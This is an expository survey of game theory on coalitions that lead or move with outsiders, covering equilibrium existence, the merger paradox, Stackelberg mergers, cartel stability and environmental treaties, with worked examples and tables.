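The proof fails if the outsiders have more than one Nash equilibrium after the coalition commits. Suppose two outsiders each choose technical standard A or B. Each earns 1 if they choose the same standard and nothing if they differ, whatever the coalition does. The coalition can make a product that works with either standard or a better one that works only with A. Its payoffs are:

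| | Both outsiders choose A | Both outsiders choose B |
|---|---|---|
| **Product for either standard** | 1 | 1 |
| **Product for A only** | 3 | 0 |

Whichever product the coalition commits to, the two outsiders can be in equilibrium with both choosing A or both choosing B. The coalition therefore has to choose between a sure payoff of 1 and an action that could bring it either 3 or nothing.

An *optimistic* leader expects the outsiders to play the equilibrium that is best for the coalition, so it judges each joint action by the highest total the coalition could get from it. It therefore makes the product for A. A *pessimistic* leader expects the equilibrium that is worst for the coalition, judges each joint action by the lowest total, and takes the guaranteed 1. Béal and colleagues credit the optimistic version to Mallozzi and Tijs.

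The guarantee still holds for an optimistic leader. If y* and z* form a partial cooperative equilibrium, z* is one of the outsiders' possible responses to y*, so the leader values y* at F(y*, z*) or more. The guarantee fails for a pessimistic leader, as the example shows. When everyone moves simultaneously, one equilibrium has the coalition making the product for A and both outsiders choosing A. The coalition gets 3 in that equilibrium but 1 as a pessimistic leader.

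A pessimistic leader can do worse than in every pure equilibrium of simultaneous play, as in the earlier game with a harmful tie. In that game the leader could break the tie with a small adjustment, but here no small adjustment helps, because each outsider strictly prefers to match the other.

Optimism and pessimism are extremes. If the coalition thinks the outsiders will choose A with probability p, the product for A is worth 3p on average, so it is the better choice whenever p is above one third. The coalition's choice might also influence the outsiders, because if both can see that it has made a product for A, each may expect the other to choose A. Neither version of the theory includes this effect, but it makes optimism more reasonable when the outsiders only need to coordinate. Pessimism suits a coalition that could not survive the bad outcome.

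The definitions also differ on what happens if an optimistic coalition is wrong. Taken literally, Béal and colleagues' definition still counts the outcome as an optimistic equilibrium if the coalition makes the product for A and both outsiders then choose B. Chakrabarti and colleagues require the outsiders to play the equilibrium the coalition hoped for, and only this stricter definition preserves the guarantee.

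It is not clear which attitude Chakrabarti, Gilles and Lazarova assumed in their 2011 paper. In their 2018 paper, they assume optimism and say they are following the earlier one. But Béal and colleagues, who include Chakrabarti, describe a 2009 draft of the earlier paper as pessimistic. Gilles and colleagues also assume pessimism, and appear to cite the 2011 paper as a precedent. Two of the three accounts therefore suggest pessimism, although the paper may have changed between draft and publication. The guarantee depends on the paper's definition, which is worth checking before relying on the results.

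### When the two equilibria exist

A game can lack either equilibrium. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that a partial cooperative equilibrium exists under these conditions:

- Each player's possible actions, and the coalition's joint actions, form a set that is bounded, includes its own limits and has no gaps.
- Payoffs change without jumps.
- As an outsider changes its own action, its payoff has a single peak or plateau. The same is true of each cooperator's private actions.
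- Each cooperator's payoff is concave in the joint action, meaning roughly that each further change in the same direction adds less than the one before.
- The coalition maximises the sum of its members' payoffs, or another measure that changes smoothly, never falls when a member gains, and has a similar single-peaked shape.

Concavity matters because the sum of two single-peaked payoffs can have two peaks. Suppose a coalition of two chooses y between 0 and 1, and an outsider chooses z between 0 and 1. One member gets (1 − z)(1 − y)² and always wants a lower y, while the other gets z·y² and always wants a higher y. Their total payoff is highest at y = 0 if z is below one half, and at y = 1 if z is above one half. The outsider wants z to equal 1 − y. If the coalition chooses y = 0, the outsider chooses z = 1, and the coalition then switches to y = 1. The outsider responds with z = 0 and the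 coalition returns to y = 0, so no partial cooperative equilibrium exists.

If this coalition leads, however, it has a best choice. The outsider responds with 1 − y, so the coalition's total is y(1 − y), which is highest when y is 1/2. A leader's joint action does not have to be a best reply to the outsiders' actions, so the conditions for a leadership equilibrium are weaker. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that an optimistic leadership equilibrium exists even if the set of joint actions has gaps and the cooperators' payoffs are not concave in the joint action. The other conditions on actions and payoffs still apply, and the coalition's measure only has to be continuous.

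The proof relies on the fact that as the joint action approaches a limit, the outsiders' equilibria can only approach equilibria of the game at that limit. New equilibria may appear at the limit, but an optimist ignores them unless they are better. The most an optimist can expect therefore never drops suddenly at the limit, so some joint action must be best.

A pessimistic coalition cannot ignore new equilibria that are worse for it. Béal and colleagues state that both optimistic and pessimistic leadership equilibria exist under similar conditions, but the claim about pessimistic equilibria is false. In one counterexample, the coalition chooses y and a single outsider chooses x, both between 0 and 1. The coalition gets x − |y − 1/2|, and the outsider gets (y − 1/2)·x.

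| Coalition's action | Outsider's best replies | Total a pessimist expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0 | −0.01 |

The coalition earns more as its action approaches one half from above, but at exactly one half it expects to earn nothing. It therefore has no best action, and no pessimistic leadership equilibrium exists. The example also contradicts the paper's theorem that both kinds of leadership equilibrium always exist in games with strategic complements. The practical loss is small, since the coalition can secure a payoff of 0.99 by choosing 0.51.

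This problem cannot arise if the coalition chooses from a finite list, or if the outsiders have only one equilibrium after each joint action. In the second case, optimistic and pessimistic coalitions make the same choice. The second case includes the shared resource game and what Gilles and colleagues call strict social purpose games, in which each player gets a share of a common benefit and bears an individual cost that rises ever more steeply with effort.

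Béal and colleagues prove that, with strategic complements, a partial cooperative equilibrium exists under simultaneous play even if actions come only in whole units, such as numbers of factories. Their condition is stronger than the usual one. In every player's payoff, a higher action by any player must make a higher action by any other more valuable, even when both actions are other people's. The coalition's summed payoff then has the same property.

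### Where the leading coalition came from

Economists studied leading coalitions in particular settings well before anyone defined them in general. Mallozzi and Tijs trace the version with simultaneous moves to a 1992 paper on environmental policy by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, and the leading coalition to Scott Barrett's 1994 paper on self-enforcing environmental agreements. Béal and colleagues list an earlier model related to Barrett's, from a 1983 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues on cartels that lead in setting prices. *Stackelberg Assumption vs. Nash Assumption in Partially Cooperative Games* (Mallozzi and Tijs, 2012) cites a 1983 analysis by Hanif Sherali, Allen Soyster and Frederic Murphy of a single leader whose followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

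The general definition is more recent. Chakrabarti and colleagues credit Debraj Ray's 2007 book on coalition formation with the underlying sequence of decisions, and Mallozzi and Tijs's *Conflict and cooperation in symmetric potential games* (2008) with first applying it to partial cooperation.

Gilles and colleagues instead credit the idea that the coalition moves first to Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*. Chander and Tulkens wanted to know what a group of countries could achieve on its own if it rejected a worldwide agreement on pollution. Earlier work had assumed that the other countries would then do whatever hurt the group most. Chander and Tulkens found this implausible and assumed instead that each outsider would act individually in its own interest.

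Their definition describes simultaneous play. They write that the result is "a Nash equilibrium between S and the remaining players", where S is the coalition, and that its members play their joint best response to the outsiders' actions. The equations also describe simultaneous play. Each member expands its emissions until the extra output from one more unit equals the extra harm to all members together. A leader would count less than the full harm, because outsiders generally cut their own emissions when the coalition pollutes more, but the equations include no such reduction.

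The confusion is understandable because Chander and Tulkens write that the coalition "looks forward to the best reply payoff" that follows from its actions, which sounds like leadership. Their formula for what a coalition can achieve maximises the members' total payoff while requiring each outsider to choose its best action, and on its own it could describe a leader's problem. But they then explain that this value is determined by the equilibrium between the coalition and the outsiders. Chakrabarti and colleagues equate that equilibrium with the partial cooperative equilibrium, and Tulkens uses the name "partial agreement Nash equilibria" in *Internal vs. Core Coalitional Stability in the Environmental Externality Game* (2014). The coalition should therefore be read as moving simultaneously with the outsiders, and the idea of a coalition that leads must come from other work.

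## Whether leading makes cooperation pay

A coalition that leads usually earns at least as much as one that moves at the same time as the outsiders. But to see whether its members gain by cooperating, we need to compare their payoffs with what they would get if nobody cooperated. In the shared-resource game with eight users, five who cooperated under simultaneous play got 1/125 each, less than the 1/81 each would have got if all eight had acted separately.

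### Why merging sellers can lose

Suppose three sellers face a price of 12 minus total output and produce at no cost. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 3 and earns 9. If two of them merge, the two remaining firms each produce 4 and earn 16. The merged firm earns 2 less than the 18 its parts earned before, and the outsider earns 7 more. The merger lowers its members' profit because the outsider raises its output from 3 to 4 when the merged firm cuts back. If the outsider had kept producing 3, the merged firm would have produced 4.5 and earned 20.25.

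*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) drew attention to this implication of Cournot's model, which economists now call the merger paradox. The merged firm would still earn 18 if it kept producing 6 and the outsider stayed at 3. But it can't commit to producing 6 under simultaneous play, because its best reply to 3 is 4.5, and the outsider knows that.

If m of n sellers merge, the merged firm earns 144/(n − m + 2)², whereas its members together earned 144m/(n + 1)² before. When four of five sellers merge, their combined profit stays at 16. In this market, a merger of less than 80 per cent of the sellers always lowers their combined profit, and the share needed to avoid a loss is often higher. At least nine of ten sellers, or 92 of a hundred, must merge for their combined profit to rise.

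Real mergers are unprofitable far less often than this example suggests. *Multi-Firm Mergers with Leaders and Followers* (Atallah, 2015) cites a review that puts the share of unprofitable mergers between 25 and 50 per cent, even though few mergers include most of an industry. Some of the profitable ones presumably succeed because they reduce costs, which the example rules out.

Laboratory mergers also did better than predicted, without any cost savings. Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007), in *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*, merged two firms in experimental markets that started with three or four. Total output was close to the prediction, but the merged firms produced significantly more than their rivals and did not lose money. In the example with three sellers, a merged firm that produced 4.5 out of a total of 8 would earn 18, as much as its two firms earned together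 before the merger. Huck and colleagues attribute the result to aspiration levels, meaning that a merged firm tries to keep up its earlier profits. This makes it behave a little like a firm that has committed to a larger output.

### What the lead adds

A leading coalition can also commit to the actions its members would have chosen separately. If the outsiders have only one possible response, the members then get the same total as they would without a coalition. Leading therefore protects the coalition's total from the merger paradox, in quantity competition and in other settings.

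In the market with n sellers, a leading coalition of m produces 6, whatever its size, and each member earns 36/(m(n − m + 1)). This is at least as much as the 144/(n + 1)² that each would earn without cooperation if

4m(n − m + 1) ≤ (n + 1)².

The condition always holds, because the right-hand side minus the left is (n + 1 − 2m)², which cannot be negative. The two sides are equal when m = (n + 1)/2, and then cooperation brings no gain. This happens when two sellers out of three cooperate. If they merge and lead, they produce 6, the outsider produces 3, and they earn 18, the same as before, so they have no reason to merge. If they merged without leading, they would earn less than 18.

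With eight sellers, each earns 1.78 if nobody cooperates. The profits with a coalition are:

| Cooperators | Each member, simultaneous play | Each member, coalition leads | Each outsider, coalition leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.13 | 2.57 | 0.73 |
| **3** | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| **4** | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| **5** | 1.15 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| **6** | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| **7** | 2.29 | 2.57 | 9.00 |
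| **8** | 4.50 | 4.50 | – |

Under simultaneous play, cooperation pays only if at least seven sellers take part. If the coalition leads, it pays at every size, with small coalitions gaining by producing more and large ones by producing less. Two sellers raise their combined output from the 2.67 they would produce separately to 6, which makes the outsiders produce less and lowers the price from 1.33 to 0.86. Seven sellers cut theirs from 9.33 to 6, which raises the price to 3. Four or five sellers would produce close to 6 anyway, so committing to 6 changes little.

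Five sellers earn 8.89 in total if they act separately and 9 as a leading coalition, a gain of about 1 per cent. If they merge before finding out whether they can commit visibly, they risk earning only the 5.76 of simultaneous play. Even if the merger cost nothing to arrange, they would have to be about 97 per cent sure of getting the lead for it to be worth the risk.

### A cartel in one market out of two

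Chakrabarti and colleagues study three firms that sell in two markets, A and B. The price in each market is the market's size minus the total output sold there. A firm that makes q units for A and Q for B pays ½(q + Q)², so producing more for one market raises the cost of producing for the other. Two of the firms form a cartel in B but still compete in A. If the cartel leads, it commits only to its output for B, and all three firms then choose their remaining outputs simultaneously.

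When both markets have size 1, the results are:

| | Member's output for B | Outsider's output for B | Member's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No cartel** | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |
| **Simultaneous play** | 0.122 | 0.204 | 0.1106 | 0.1222 |
| **Cartel leads** | 0.149 | 0.182 | 0.1116 | 0.1151 |

The merger paradox appears under simultaneous play and disappears when the cartel leads. A leading cartel cuts its output by less than under simultaneous play because it allows for the outsider's expansion. Its members gain only 0.4 per cent compared with having no cartel, while the outsider gains 3.6 per cent.

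The cartel can also be profitable without leading if B is the smaller market. When the members cut their output for B, they can produce more cheaply for A and expand there, while the outsider expands in B and cuts back in A. If A is large enough relative to B, the members' gain in A outweighs their loss in B. Chakrabarti and colleagues find that the paradox arises only if B is larger than about 0.775 times the size of A. With sizes of 5 for A and 3 for B, each member earns 1.903 without a cartel, 1.908 if the cartel and the outsider choose simultaneously, and 1.910 if the cartel leads.

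They also conclude that a leading cartel makes all three firms better off. This is true in both examples but not for every pair of market sizes. If A has size 1 and B has size 0.3, their formulas for the firms' outputs imply that the outsider earns 0.0611 when the cartel leads and 0.0623 without a cartel. The outsider makes most of its money in A, where the cartel's members now compete harder.

### If outsiders do not react

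Cooperation can be worthwhile even when the outsiders do not react and leading therefore adds nothing. In an example from Chakrabarti and colleagues, two members choose y₁ and y₂. The part of the first member's payoff that depends on these choices is −(y₁ − 1)² + 2y₂ − 3, and the second member's is the same with the roles exchanged. If they choose separately, each chooses 1 and this part of each payoff is −1. If they choose together, each chooses 2 and it is 0. The outsiders affect only a separate part of the payoffs, so as long as they do not react, each member gains 1 from cooperating, with or without the lead.

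The members of a coalition may not need an agreement to cooperate if their interests already coincide. When each member receives an equal share of the same benefit from the joint action, the choice that is best for the coalition is also best for each member, given what the others do. The cooperative outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. The members might still need to talk, because they could otherwise settle on a worse equilibrium.

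The pollution treaty from the same paper shows how much a coalition can gain without leading. If three countries have nine units of labour each, each has a utility of −3 without a treaty. If two of them sign, their utility rises to −0.75 and the third country's to 3.75. The outsider benefits from the cleaner air but does not emit more, so the signatories avoid the kind of loss that merging sellers suffer.

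This depends on the assumption that a unit of emissions does the same harm however polluted the world already is. If an extra unit did less harm in a cleaner world, the outsider would respond to the treaty by polluting more, and the order of moves would matter again.

Chakrabarti, Gilles and Lazarova (2011) found that leading also makes no difference in a game of voluntary contributions to a public good. That cannot be true of all public goods. Suppose three people contribute to a good that is worth 10X − X²/2 to each of them, where X is the total contribution, so each additional unit is worth less than the last. Contributing x costs the contributor x²/2.

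| | Each member gives | Outsider gives | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No cooperation** | 2.50 | 2.50 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| **Two cooperate, simultaneous play** | 3.33 | 1.67 | 43.06 | 47.22 |
| **Two cooperate and lead** | 2.50 | 2.50 | 43.75 | 43.75 |

The merger paradox appears here too. The two cooperators give more, the third person gives less, and the cooperators end up worse off than if they had never agreed. If they lead, they anticipate this response and give no more than they would have given separately, which avoids the loss but also removes everything their cooperation had added to the public good.

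### If the outsiders' reaction helps

In price competition, outsiders usually respond to a coalition's higher price by raising their own, so cooperation can be profitable even when all firms set prices simultaneously. The 2011 paper includes an example based on Steven Salop's model, in which firms are evenly spaced around a circle, buyers live all around it, and each buyer weighs a firm's price against its distance. Cooperators earn more than outsiders in this example, whereas the outsider earned more in the two-market cartel.

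A firm's position can matter as much as whether it cooperates. In the standard version of the model, each firm competes directly only with its two neighbours. Suppose five firms have no production costs, and two neighbours set their prices jointly while the others choose theirs at the same time. The two cooperators earn 25 per cent more than they would without cooperation. The outsiders next to them earn 36 per cent more, because the cooperators' higher prices send buyers to them. The outsider on the far side, which benefits only indirectly, earns 17 per cent more.

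### Several leaders at once

In 1984 Hanif Sherali extended the model from one leading firm to several, which choose their outputs simultaneously before the followers respond. He showed that an equilibrium exists and is unique when the leaders have identical costs that rise at a constant or increasing rate. Julien later relaxed these conditions, allowing costs to differ between firms and some firms' costs to rise at a decreasing rate.

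Atallah solves the case with straight-line demand and no production costs. If the price is 12 minus total output and there are L leaders and F followers, each leader produces 12/(L + 1) and earns

144/((L + 1)²(F + 1)).

A follower's profit is a leader's profit divided by F + 1. We can use these formulas to separate the effects of leading and cooperating. If five of eight sellers lead but compete with one another, they produce so much that they earn only 1.00 each, less than the 1.78 they would earn if all eight moved simultaneously and competed. If the five cooperate without leading, they earn 1.15 each. They earn more than 1.78 only if they do both, which raises their profit to 1.80 each.

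A second leading coalition can eliminate the gain. When one pair of sellers leads six outsiders, each member of the pair earns 2.57. If another pair also leads, the members of both pairs earn 1.60 each, less than they would without any cooperation, because neither pair can still count on everyone else responding to its output. In *When multiple merged entities lead in stackelberg oligopolies*, Ferrarese studies markets where several merged firms, possibly of different sizes, lead at once.

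If all eight sellers form pairs and the four pairs choose simultaneously, each seller earns 2.88. A single pair would lose by cooperating without moving first, because the six independent outsiders would expand their output, but here every pair restrains its output. Beaudry, Cahuc and Kempf (2000), in *Is it Harmful to Allow Partial Cooperation?*, prove that when all players belong to groups of equal size, forming groups can leave them worse off than both full cooperation and no cooperation only if a player's action helps its own group and harms the others, or the reverse. In the quantity market, a seller's extra output harms all the other sellers, including its partner, so profits with pairs lie between those under no cooperation and full cooperation.

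Beaudry and colleagues took their question from a 1988 study of wage bargaining by Lars Calmfors and John Driffill, in which employment was lowest when unions bargained industry by industry, rather than firm by firm or for the whole economy. Their conclusions do not hold for the members of a single coalition, although they expected them to hold broadly for groups of unequal size. When two of eight sellers cooperate under simultaneous play, the pair loses even though extra output harms everyone, but the eight sellers' combined profit rises.

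### Mergers between leaders and followers

If leaders merge only with leaders, or followers only with followers, and no firm changes role, the old threshold applies again. Atallah shows that such a merger is profitable only if at least 80 per cent of the group takes part. The number of followers scales every leader's profit by the same factor, so it does not affect whether a merger among leaders is profitable.

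A leader that absorbs followers always gains. With two leaders and two followers, each leader earns 5.33 and each follower 1.78, so one of each earns 7.11 together. If a leader and a follower merge and the new firm leads, it earns 8. The merged firm produces the same 4 units as the leader did alone and drops the follower's output. The remaining follower makes up only half of the lost output, so the price rises from 1.33 to 2. *Big fish eat small fish* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2001) found that a merger of two firms can be profitable without cost savings if a strong firm takes over a weak one, and that such mergers reduce welfare.

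Adding leaders to a merger can make it unprofitable. Atallah considers a market with ten leaders and ten followers, in which six of the followers merge with some of the leaders. The merger is profitable with one or two leaders, unprofitable with three to five, and profitable again with six or more. Each additional leader gives up a substantial profit of its own, and the leaders outside the merger expand. The higher price makes up for these losses only when the merger includes most of the leaders. In Cournot's market, by contrast, enlarging a profitable merger never makes it unprofitable.

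In 1990, Andrew Daughety examined a different merger, in which two followers combine and become a leader. With one leader and seven followers, the two followers earn 1.13 together before the merger and 2.67 after. The price falls from 0.75 to 0.67, so buyers gain even though the market has one fewer firm. The existing leader's profit falls from 4.50 to 2.67. In this market, such a merger lowers the price whenever there are more than 2L + 3 followers, where L is the number of leaders before the merger.

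All of the two followers' gain comes from becoming a leader. If the merged firm remained a follower, it would earn 0.73 instead of 1.13. Daughety's result is therefore a weak argument for permitting mergers unless there is reason to expect the new firm to move first. In *Mergers, welfare, and concentration*, Feltovich (2001) makes the related point that a merger's effects in this model depend on how the firms behave before and after it, as well as on how many remain.

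Daughety also found that a market with leaders and followers is more concentrated and better for welfare than one where the same firms all move at once. Ino and Matsumura, in *How Many Firms Should Be Leaders?*, looked beyond linear demand and constant unit costs and found that this result always holds with enough leaders, but not always with few. If followers can enter freely, it holds for any number of leaders.

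The effects of takeovers by leaders can also depend on production costs. In Heywood and McGinty's *Leading and merging* (2008), each extra unit costs more than the last, so a leader that takes over followers can produce its output more cheaply by spreading it over more plants. These mergers are always profitable for the participants. They can also harm rivals outside the merger and raise welfare, neither of which happens in Atallah's market with costless production.

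## Which leading coalitions hold together

A coalition can break up even when its members get a higher payoff than they would without it. A member deciding whether to leave compares its payoff with what it would get as an outsider while the others keep cooperating, and outsiders often do better than members.

### The test for a stable coalition

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, turned this comparison into a test with two parts. Let M(m) be a member's payoff and O(m) an outsider's payoff when the coalition has m members.

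- The coalition is *internally stable* if M(m) ≥ O(m − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- It is *externally stable* if O(m) ≥ M(m + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If a member leaves, the remaining members will choose a new joint action, so the leaver can't expect to earn what outsiders earn now. A coalition can therefore be stable even if outsiders earn more than its members.

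In a version of the dominant-producer model used for OPEC, a cartel is the leader and every firm has the same rising costs. Outsiders always earn more than cartel members because only the members hold back output to keep the price up. George Stigler remarked in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

In one of their examples, n firms face a demand of n(1 − p) at price p, and producing q units costs q²/2. With ten firms, the profits in thousandths are:

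| Cartel members | Price | Member's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.500 | – | 125.0 |
| **2** | 0.505 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| **3** | 0.512 | 127.9 | 130.8 |
| **4** | 0.521 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
| **10** | 0.667 | 166.7 | – |

A member of a three-firm cartel earns 127.9 and would earn 127.5 if it left. An outsider earns 130.8 and would earn 130.2 if it joined. A cartel of three is therefore stable, and d'Aspremont and colleagues find that three is the only stable size in this example for any industry of four or more firms. Such a cartel raises the price by 2.3 per cent in an industry of ten firms, but by only about 0.02 per cent in an industry of a hundred firms with demand ten times as large.

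A stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. We can construct one by starting with one firm and adding another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. The last firm to join gained by doing so and would lose by leaving, so every cartel formed in this way is internally stable. The process ends when no outsider wants to join or none is left. It could end with a single firm, so the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation. If the firms are infinitely small, one firm's departure does not affect the price, so every member gains by leaving and no cartel is stable.

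### Five users out of eight

Gilles and colleagues apply the same test to the shared resource with eight users. A leading coalition of any size takes half of the resource, and the outsiders then divide most of the rest. The payoffs in thousandths are:

| Members | Member's payoff | Payoff if it left | Outsider's payoff | Payoff if it joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 17.9 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 13.9 |
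| **3** | 13.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| **4** | 12.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| **5** | 12.5 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 13.9 |
| **6** | 13.9 | 15.6 | 27.8 | 17.9 |
| **7** | 17.9 | 27.8 | 62.5 | 31.3 |

Only a coalition of five is stable. Outsiders want to join a coalition of two, three or four, and members want to leave one of six or seven. Full cooperation among all eight is unstable because each member would get 31.3 by staying and 62.5 by leaving.

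Compared with no cooperation, the coalition of five reduces total use only from 8/9 to 7/8. Each member's payoff rises by about 1 per cent, while an outsider's rises by 27 per cent. Together, the eight users gain 7 per cent of what full cooperation would give them, so Gilles and colleagues' claim that partial cooperation "significantly improves" welfare seems too strong.

Larger groups do even worse. With six or more users, the stable coalition is always just over half of them. In a group of a hundred, 51 users cooperate, which raises the share of the resource left over from 1/101 to 1/100. For n users, the stable size is close to (n + 1)/2, the size at which a leading coalition in this game gains nothing by cooperating.

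The test also assumes that anyone may join. Each member of a coalition of two gets 17.9, which would drop to 13.9 if a third user joined, so the two would rather keep the coalition closed. If they can, it will stay at two members, and total use will be 13/14, higher than without any cooperation.

Even so, cooperation in this game depends on the coalition moving first. If the coalition and the outsiders choose simultaneously, no coalition is stable. In a coalition of five, for example, a member would get 8 by staying and 27.8 by leaving.

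### Social purpose games

Gilles and colleagues place the shared resource in a wider class that they call *social purpose games*. If player i contributes xᵢ and all contributions add up to X, the player's payoff in the main version is

αᵢ·H(X) − gᵢ(xᵢ).

H(X) is a benefit common to all players, αᵢ is the weight player i puts on it, and gᵢ is that player's cost. Public goods and pollution control fit this form. If the benefit rises at a constant or falling rate and the costs rise at a constant or increasing rate, total contributions in a Nash equilibrium never exceed the amount best for the group.

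The stability analysis assumes that the players with the highest weights cooperate, so only the member with the lowest weight and the outsider with the highest need to be checked. The member stays if the extra cost of membership, divided by that member's weight, is no more than the resulting increase in the common benefit.

This condition restates the test for a particular class of games but does not prove that a stable coalition exists. According to the paper's abstract, strict social purpose games, in which individual costs rise ever more steeply, have one. A counterexample is the game in which three players have weights of 1, 1 and 2, the common benefit equals total contributions, and each player's cost is the square of its own contribution.

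| | Player 1 (weight 1) | Player 2 (weight 1) | Player 3 (weight 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No cooperation** | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| **Players 2 and 3 cooperate** | 3.25 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| **All three cooperate** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

Player 1 would leave the coalition of three, and player 2 would then leave the coalition of two. Player 3 could afford to pay player 2 to stay, but the definition of stability does not allow payments. The paper's introduction makes the narrower claim that stable coalitions emerge in a subclass of strict games, which is all the results support.

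To fit the shared resource into the class, Gilles and colleagues take the logarithm of each payoff, which turns x(1 − X) into log x + log(1 − X). This does not change which of two outcomes a player prefers, so the best replies and Nash equilibria stay the same. But a coalition maximises the sum of its members' payoffs, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the coalition now maximises the product of the original payoffs instead of their sum.

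When users are identical, it makes little difference whether a coalition maximises the sum of its members' payoffs or the sum of the logarithms of those payoffs. It takes half of the resource either way, but with logarithms it has to divide that half equally. Suppose instead that a leading coalition has two members, and one gets three times as much value from each unit as the other. To maximise the sum of the payoffs, the coalition gives the whole half to the member who values it more. The other gets nothing and would leave unless compensated. With logarithms, the factor of three only adds a constant, so the coalition gives each member a quarter of the resource. Whether a coalition holds together can therefore depend on which sum it maximises.

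The transformed game is also outside the strict class, because that class requires the common benefit to rise with the players' actions, and here it decreases as users take more. The stability of the coalition of five users out of eight follows from the payoffs in the table and does not depend on the general results.

### Large treaties that change little

Environmental treaties are the main application of the stability test. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) traces the usual model to the cartel paper by d'Aspremont and colleagues. In that model, countries first decide whether to sign, then choose how much to emit.

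In the simplest version, each unit of abatement (a cut in emissions) is worth the same, so outsiders do not react and leading makes no difference, as in the earlier pollution treaty. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through an example of this type with ten countries, taken from Scott Barrett's research:

| Signatories | Signatory's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Total payoff |
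|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| **2** | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| **3** | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| **4** | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| **10** | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country is indifferent between signing the treaty and staying out, and a fourth would rather stay out. The stable treaty with three signatories secures about 12 per cent of the possible gain. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) shows that the number of signatories in a stable treaty depends on how countries benefit from their own emissions. It is three if the benefit is quadratic and two if it is logarithmic.

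The order of moves matters if each extra unit of abatement is worth less than the last. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) let the signatories move first, unlike Carraro and Siniscalco, and found that the stable treaty could include anywhere from very few countries to all of them.

His payoffs have the following form. Suppose that ten countries each emit a tenth of the world's pollution. If they remove a share Q of it between them, each country gets a benefit of 100·(1 − (1 − Q)²), and a country that removes a share q pays K·q². The stable sizes and average payoffs are:

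| K | Stable size, simultaneous play | Stable size, signatories lead | Payoff with no treaty | Payoff with stable leading treaty | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | none | 10 | 99.89 | 99.90 | 99.90 |
| **100** | none | 6 | 98.35 | 98.48 | 99.01 |
| **1,600** | none | 3 | 59.76 | 66.35 | 86.21 |
| **10,000** | 2 | 2 | 16.53 | 18.67 | 50.00 |

When abatement is cheap, every country signs, but the countries would have removed almost all the pollution without a treaty. When abatement is expensive and cooperation could bring large gains, only two or three countries sign. Barrett called this the paradox of cooperation, and concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

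### Emissions cannot be negative

The treaty of ten in the first row depends on an impossible reaction. If one country left, the other nine would cut pollution less and leave more of the work to it. The country that left would respond by removing 11.8 per cent of the world's pollution, although it emits only 10 per cent.

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the leadership model for cases where emissions never become negative. They found that with more than four countries there is exactly one stable treaty, with two, three or four signatories. In the example above, emissions stay non-negative for every possible treaty only if K is at least about 1,500, which rules out the first two rows.

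*Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* puts the limit in the basic model at three signatories. But with five countries and K equal to 120, the only stable treaty has four signatories, and no country ever removes more than it emits.

These small numbers come from leaving out cheap abatement, not from the bound on emissions itself. If K is 100 and we simply forbid countries to remove more than they emit, the treaty of six remains stable. The evidence for small treaties is therefore strongest where abatement is expensive.

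Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis also found that signatories' welfare is almost at its lowest when the treaty is stable. The same is true of the shared resource. Members of a small leading coalition do well because outsiders make up for what the members take. Outsiders join to escape this burden, and each new member reduces what the other members get. Outsiders stop joining soon after their payoff overtakes a member's, which happens close to the point where members do worst.

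### When leading improves a treaty

For a long time, comparisons of leading and simultaneous treaties relied on particular payoff functions and simulations. *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2021) proves more general results for identical countries, though its proofs assume that best replies are linear. If abatement levels are strategic substitutes, a leading treaty of a given size abates less than one that moves simultaneously with the outsiders. The signatories gain and the outsiders lose, so the largest stable treaty is at least as big when the signatories lead. *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) proves this result about treaty size for a generic payoff function in a public good game.

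A treaty may attract more signatories if they lead, but it abates less at any given size, so leadership can make the world better or worse off. If K is 1,600, three countries sign a treaty when signatories lead and none do otherwise, and leadership raises the average payoff by 6.6. If K is 10,000, the stable treaty has two signatories either way. Countries then remove 10.5 per cent of the pollution and receive an average payoff of 18.7 if the signatories lead, compared with 10.7 per cent and 19.0 if they do not.

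Abatement can also be a strategic complement if countries can adapt to pollution, for example by building sea walls. When other countries abate more, a country needs less protection and so adapts less. Each remaining unit of pollution then harms it more, which gives it a stronger reason to abate. If this effect outweighs the falling value of extra abatement, the country responds by abating more too.

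Finus and colleagues find that, for a given treaty size, leading then benefits everyone, but outsiders more than signatories. This makes staying out more attractive, so leading no longer favours larger treaties. With the payoff function they study, stable treaties are larger when signatories and outsiders move simultaneously, and can include every country.

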